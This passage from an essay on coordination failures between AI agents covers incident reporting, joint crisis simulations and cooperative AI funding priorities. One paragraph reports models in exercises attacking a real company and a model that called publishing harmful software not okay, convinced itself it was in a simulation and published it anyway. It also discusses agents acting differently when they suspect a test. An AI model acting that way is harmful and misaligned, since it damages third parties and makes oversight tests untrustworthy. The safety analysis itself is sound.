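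Searching for miscoordination would be harder. A web address in a test that should have been offline is easy to search for, but no single word identifies a deal in which two agents interpreted silence differently. Companies could instead look for signs of miscoordination, such as orders a person cancelled within a day, deals an agent had to restart, or long waits in which each side expected the other to act. Agents could report these automatically, which would take less effort than having a busy nurse fill in a form.

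A confidential system for agents would also face a problem that NASA's doesn't. NASA can remove the names from a report and the report stays useful, because any crew might misunderstand the same instruction. But a report of a clash between two agents loses some of its most useful information if it omits their makers and versions. A neutral body could instead tell the two makers privately and publish only the rule that the agents had interpreted differently. Immunity would also have to work differently, because AI companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity rather than losing a licence, as pilots do, and a regulator can't promise that customers won't sue.

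### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days if someone may have died because of the incident, and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and running power networks, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the reporting duty has little practical effect. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

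California has required the developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027.

These laws cover few near misses. In the EU, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm such as a death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Most of California's categories involve an injury, a death or a catastrophe, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

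The reporting laws don't fit failures between two companies' agents well. Suppose two agents that help to run a power network clash and cause a blackout. Once the EU's rules apply, both providers may have to report, since the law covers systems that cause harm indirectly. An authority that received both reports could combine them. But each provider reports on its own system, and one that sees nothing wrong in its own log may not realise it has anything to report. An agent that orders a clinic's vaccines probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

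### Rehearsing a crisis

Simulation doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, and it can produce rare events as often as testers need them. Suppose an outage interrupts an order halfway in one encounter in 10,000. Two companies could stage 300 such outages in an afternoon. If their agents handled all 300 without failing, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that they fail in fewer than 1 per cent of these outages. That would mean such outages cause failures in fewer than one encounter in a million. Showing the same thing without simulation would take 3 million ordinary encounters with no such failure.

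A joint exercise would need the versions of the agents that customers actually use, with their normal safeguards, in a copy of the marketplace where they interact. The organisers could cut off one company's model, delay messages, send two agents contradictory instructions, or halt all trading and restart it. The people who would handle a real crisis should take part from their usual desks. The robotaxi companies' five support teams, for example, would have to clear a junction where each company's cars were waiting for another's to move. Afterwards, a neutral referee would combine the records and measure how long each company took to notice the problem, contact the others and stop its agents. The companies would then have to fix the problems and run the exercise again.

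Other industries already rehearse crises. In 2013, British banks, market operators and regulators rehearsed a large cyber-attack in an exercise called Waking Shark II. The report recommended choosing a single industry body to coordinate communications during an attack, and reminded firms to tell their regulators promptly. North American electricity companies respond to simulated attacks on the grid every two years in an exercise called GridEx. Reports on it have called for better backup communications, because crews restoring power may have to work without ordinary telephones. Both exercises revealed, without a real disaster, weak links between organisations that none of them would have found by testing itself. Such an exercise should catch mistakes like OpenAI's email to a public inbox.

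A simulated crisis covers only what its designers imagine. In July 2011 the Belgian-French bank Dexia comfortably passed a Europe-wide stress test, which measured whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses. By October it needed a government rescue because other lenders had stopped providing the short-term loans it relied on, a risk the test hadn't examined. Near misses are a useful complement to simulations because they can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate.

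Simulations can also affect real systems. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened during exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the models connected. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The misunderstanding between the two companies was the closest thing to miscoordination in these cases, and an exercise with five companies would create more opportunities for one.

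An agent may also act differently if it thinks a situation is staged. In the second case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and published the software. An agent that made the opposite mistake, or correctly recognised a test, might double-check orders it would normally let through. The test result would then be misleading even if the agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

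Some airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag, so the operator can't tell a drill from ordinary work. A marketplace could similarly mix staged orders with real ones and cancel the staged ones before anything shipped. This would work for misread messages and interrupted orders, but no one could safely simulate a citywide blackout during real taxi journeys.

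### Who would pay?

A company that reports a near miss or runs a joint exercise bears the cost and the embarrassment, while its competitors also learn from it. In aviation, taxpayers fund NASA's reporting system through the FAA. Electricity customers ultimately fund the body that runs GridEx through charges. For AI agents, a government could pay, or a large marketplace could require companies to take part in regular exercises as a condition of entry and charge each one a fee.

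AI companies have done some of this work without a legal order. Anthropic searched its own records and asked METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models but didn't test how the models worked together. Outside pressure contributed to some of the later disclosures. Hugging Face announced the July break-in five days before OpenAI confirmed its role, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the review that followed.

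Governments have also had to organise some of the shared rehearsals. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from public bodies and companies to practise responding to a security incident involving AI. They rehearsed how people should share information about an attack, which would help in any crisis, but did not test how rival companies' agents would behave towards each other.

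## Should cooperative AI research put conflict ahead of coordination?

Charities and public research funders could also pay for joint exercises and other work on coordination. But much of the field that studies cooperation between AI systems concentrates on conflict, partly because it considers conflict more neglected, meaning that others will leave more of the needed work undone. If companies will make their agents coordinate because customers want it, a charity that pays for the same research adds little. It would do more good by funding work that companies have no reason to do, which on this view is mostly work on conflict.

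### Where the argument comes from

*Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory curriculum, briefly gives two reasons for concentrating on mixed-motive settings: most real interactions are of this kind, and they create especially important and difficult problems. It describes the challenges of fully cooperative settings, where agents share all their goals, as "more likely to be driven by commercial incentives".

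That claim is modest, since it does not imply that companies will solve every coordination problem. The unit offers no evidence of how much progress they will make. For more detail, it refers students to the survey by Hammond and colleagues, who expect miscoordination to shrink as AI becomes more capable. This is a separate argument, but not independent support, because Hammond is the Foundation's research director.

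In an essay from 2020, Critch scored ten areas of AI research on how much they help to prevent disasters on the scale of human extinction, and on how neglected they are. One area was multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error while interacting. These are four of the ten areas, scored out of 10:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
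|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave multi-agent learning a low helpfulness score because he thought its most likely use was to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. His neglect score for the field falls to zero because agents that learn together keep setting each other new problems, which makes them useful for training more capable AI. He did not base either score on customers' willingness to pay for compatible agents.

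The scores, which Critch calls entirely subjective, also cover the whole field, including agents that compete, so they don't rank conflict above coordination. Critch says the multi-agent projects that could help most are those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive tasks, which might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. But Critch warns that even this work could help machines cooperate with each other at people's expense.

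Elsewhere in the essay, Critch expects robustness research to attract plenty of effort because companies can't sell products that stop working when conditions change. An unfamiliar partner is one such change, so this reasoning could extend to ordinary coordination failures. But Critch expects work on side effects to stay neglected, partly because harm is easier to punish legally when one party is responsible. No single party was responsible for the double vaccine delivery. Critch's reasoning therefore suggests that companies will work on some coordination problems and neglect others.

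### What funders pay for

The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant rules have followed the priority argument fairly closely. In *Research Grants 2025*, the Foundation told applicants that the most important failures occur when agents have different objectives, so it was "significantly less likely" to rate work on fully cooperative settings highly for impact. It gave coordination between self-driving vehicles as an example of an application narrower than the work it most wanted to fund. It was also unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, since such research can usually attract other money. For one research area, the Foundation went further and said in *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* that it didn't expect to fund any work in which agents share rewards.

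Even so, the Foundation has funded some coordination work. Its list of grants (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) includes $150,974 for Eugene Vinitsky's project "Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams".

A larger programme followed in June 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered up to $10 million for research on large populations of agents that belong to different principals. The research agenda, published as Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, explicitly includes reducing miscoordination. It also covers failures that spread from agent to agent, and "circuit breakers" that could stabilise a volatile network, much as trading halts do on a stock exchange.

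The funders expect market forces to solve some of these problems and miss others. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers consider whether a clear market, coordination or incentive failure makes a commercial solution unlikely for each proposal. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work that mainly improves agents' general ability to cooperate without a clear safety reason. It also excludes simple games with no credible link to realistic conditions, and methods for making individual agents more cooperative if researchers test them only on single agents or pairs. A study of two agents choosing left or right would probably fail these tests, but a study of how a thousand agents from five companies behave during an outage might pass.

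The 2026 call therefore sorts coordination research by whether companies are likely to do it, whereas under the 2025 rules the main question was whether the agents shared a goal. The Foundation now shares the decisions with other funders, so this difference may not mean that its own view has changed.

### Why conflict may be harder to fix

Companies profit from agents that coordinate well, but they can also profit from agents that bargain hard. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out in its curriculum that companies have clear financial incentives to make agents strategic and difficult to exploit, as well as helpful. A clinic would pay for an agent that got its vaccines 5 per cent cheaper, although the wholesaler would lose what the clinic gained. If the wholesaler bought an equally stubborn agent, more of their deals would collapse. The profit motive that helps with miscoordination could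 therefore make conflict worse.

According to the curriculum, today's language models are very accommodating and their clashes of interest are not yet causing obvious harm, but this is expected to change. Students read Anthropic's account of letting its model Claude run a small office shop, then consider how Claude would behave if it were trained to do the job better. One likely change is that it would give less away.

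Greater skill may not solve the problem either. Torges illustrates this with the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In the version used in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), each person gets a payoff of 3 for going together to their favourite, 2 for going together to the other concert, and 0 for going alone. A natural solution to this version is to toss a coin that both can see, which gives each of them 2.5 on average.

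Now suppose that going to Bach together gives the first person 4 and the second 1, while going to Stravinsky together gives each of them 2. Stastny and colleagues show that three reasonable ideas of fairness then recommend three different answers:

| | Both hear Bach | Both hear Stravinsky | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |
| Total | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
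| Payoff of the worse-off person | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| The two payoffs multiplied | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

An agent designed to maximise the total would go to Bach, and one designed to help the worse-off person would go to Stravinsky. Both would end up alone, although neither made a mistake or acted selfishly. They could first negotiate over which idea of fairness to use, but each idea favours one of them, so the same disagreement would recur, which Torges describes as "incompatibility problems all the way down".

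People's ideas of fairness differ too. Torges cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers among Western university students were usually 42 to 48 per cent, but in 15 small-scale societies they ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. An agent that learned what to offer in one setting might make offers that an agent from another setting would reject. Rejecting a low offer can be sensible, because an agent known to accept anything will get bad offers.

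Holding out can earn a person more than giving in when the same two people interact repeatedly. In the version with payoffs of 3 and 2, a person who gives in at once earns 200 over 100 concerts. A person who holds out through 33 failures earns 201 if the other then gives in for the remaining 67.

Agents may also disagree about facts that are hard to check. Suppose one agent demands 30 and threatens to cause a loss of 100 if the other refuses. The second agent should give in only if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the threat is real. If it estimates 20 per cent, it will refuse. If the first agent expected it to estimate 50 per cent and has already bound itself to carry out the threat, both may suffer a loss that neither wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, thinks such disagreements could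 persist even between very intelligent agents. Each has reasons to hide what it knows, so past behaviour may not reveal enough.

### Choosing the same equilibrium

When two agents interact repeatedly, a great many patterns of behavior can be stable, because each agent can punish the other for deviating. An agent built for one pattern may punish an agent built for another, even if their principals would have accepted either pattern. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that developers may need to agree in advance on how their agents will choose among possible agreements.

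Some researchers reply that this is one case of a simpler problem, which is that an agent doesn't know enough about its partner. If just one of the two knew what the other would do, it could adapt, and the result would usually be reasonably good. Agents with identical goals, such as the British and French drivers, fail to coordinate for the same reason. If this reply is right, research on predicting unfamiliar partners would help with both conflict and coordination, and the need to choose between equilibria would not be enough reason to treat conflict as a special case.

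However, knowing what a partner will do is enough for coordination only if the agent is willing to adapt. A driver who learns that the oncoming car will keep right loses nothing by keeping right too. But an agent that prefers Bach and learns that its partner will insist on Stravinsky has to accept a worse outcome to coordinate, and its maker may have designed it to refuse.

Stastny and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by training simple agents separately and then pairing them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated with partners from other training runs. In games with several reasonable agreements, they did slightly worse when both followed the same idea of fairness and much worse when they followed different ones.

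In one of these games, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They could take some coins only by stepping on them together. Always doing this produced the greatest total but benefited one agent more than the other. They could reduce the inequality if the disadvantaged agent sometimes took a coin of its own colour instead. Scores ran from 0 for a complete breakdown to 1 for the best result under either idea of fairness:

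| | Second agent seeks the greatest total | Second agent limits inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent seeks the greatest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent limits inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents sometimes punished a partner for trying to make the outcome fairer, because they mistook the attempt for cheating. This probably explains the score of 0.12. When the two agents swapped ideas of fairness, they scored 0.92, probably because each was then following the idea that favoured its partner.

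An agent that accepted either idea first checked whether its partner was merely following a different one. If so, it picked again at random from the ideas it accepted. It punished only real cheating. Making the first agent flexible in this way raised the figure from 0.12 to 0.91. But a flexible agent ends up accepting a stubborn partner's terms, so a company that builds flexibility into its agent may lose out to one that doesn't.

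Stastny and colleagues show that if both agents insist on agreements that are stable in the game-theoretic sense, neither can do better than accept the other's terms. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that insists on Bach against a partner that insists on Stravinsky can get a payoff of at most 2, which it could also get by giving in. Companies that expect their agents to meet stubborn partners therefore have some reason to make those agents flexible.

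These were small programs that knew each other's payoffs and couldn't talk. Language models could discuss what would be fair before they act, and Torges thinks many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to agree. But companies may not train them to be reasonable. Torges also thinks developers should settle what counts as fair early, before they know which rule will favour them. This is a good reason not to delay conflict research, though coordination problems can also become harder to fix with time, as happened in Sweden.

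### When both companies want the other to change

One objection to putting conflict first is that many coordination problems are partly conflicts over whose convention to adopt. Stastny and colleagues treat bargaining problems as coordination problems in which the parties want to agree but prefer different agreements.

The hospital robots can become such a case. Suppose a shared rule for doorways would be worth 10 to each maker, but changing a robot's rule costs 6. With company A's result first, the payoffs are:

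| | B keeps its rule | B changes its rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rule** | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |
| **A changes its rule** | 4, 10 | −6, −6 |

Each company would rather change than leave the robots stuck, but it would prefer the other to change. If changing cost nothing, the companies would have a pure common interest. The same jam in the doorway is therefore a coordination problem if a researcher leaves out the cost of 6, and a conflict if the researcher includes it.

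This overlap weakens the claim that companies will fix coordination by default, since each may wait for the other to pay. Conflict researchers can also reply that a fair way to divide the 6 would get the robots moving. The objection is therefore a better argument against sorting projects by label than against studying conflict.

### Counting the harm that remains

A more serious objection is that funders should judge neglect by how much harm will remain after companies have done what they would do anyway. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that if nobody did anything, coordination failures would cause 100 units of harm and conflict would cause 60. If companies will prevent 90 per cent of the harm from coordination failures but only 20 per cent of the harm from conflict, 10 units will remain from coordination failures and 48 from conflict, so conflict should come first.

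But the 90 per cent may apply only to ordinary failures. If 60 of the 100 comes from crises that the companies' fixes miss, they will prevent 90 per cent of the other 40. That leaves 4 from ordinary failures and 60 from crises:

| | Coordination | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if nobody acts | 100 | 60 |
| Harm left if the companies' fixes work equally well everywhere | 10 | 48 |
| Harm left if their coordination fixes miss crises | 64 | 48 |

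The ranking now flips, as it does with these numbers whenever crises account for more than about 42 of the original 100. If they account for 60, coordination comes first even if companies do nothing about conflict. A company could truthfully report that it had fixed nine in ten ordinary coordination failures while most of the harm remained.

Conflict can also cause crises, and people who fear wars between AI systems would say that 60 is far too low. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the case for its work is clearest for people who give special weight to preventing suffering. Two funders could therefore agree on every forecast and still rank the problems differently if they weigh suffering differently.

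The choice also depends on how much of the remaining harm research can prevent. In the example, a grant that removed 5 per cent of the remaining coordination harm would prevent 3.2, while one of the same size that removed 10 per cent of the remaining conflict harm would prevent 4.8. Rare crises may be especially hard to study, which favours conflict, although some have simple remedies, like the rule for pilots. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing only the worst conflicts should be easier than making AI cooperate well in general, though it admits that more general research might be the best way to prevent them.

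Work that the market will eventually do can still be worth funding if the funding makes it happen sooner. The Foundation wrote in its 2025 rules that it avoids work likely to happen "(soon)" without its support. Suppose coordination failures cause 100 units of harm a year, and companies will eventually prevent 90 of them, but only after five years. A researcher who brings that fix forward by one year prevents 90 units of harm.

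### What each side would need to show

Nobody has measured the quantities in the example, so the dispute is mostly about forecasts. People who want to put conflict first would need to show that coordination failures between different companies' agents are falling with each release, including during outages and other crises. Better scores with copies of the same model wouldn't be enough. They would also need evidence that companies will adopt what conflict research produces, since a fairer bargaining method does little good if every company prefers an agent that exploits it.

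Those who want more work on coordination would need to show that much of the harm comes from failures that companies will miss, and that researchers can find and fix these failures first. Their case would be stronger if joint exercises repeatedly found dangerous mismatches that companies hadn't known about or had knowingly left unfixed. If companies fixed most of these mismatches within weeks, funders would have reason to pay for the exercises and leave the repairs to them.

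One study could test several of these claims. It would put the same commercial agents through ordinary deals and simulated outages, sometimes with shared goals and sometimes with partly opposed ones, and repeat the tests after each major release. If agents with shared goals improved in both settings while those with partly opposed goals didn't, the case for putting conflict first would be much stronger. If agents with shared goals improved only in ordinary deals, the case would be weaker. Schmidt Sciences and its partners have made realistic test environments the first item on their research agenda, and these would be useful whatever the study found.
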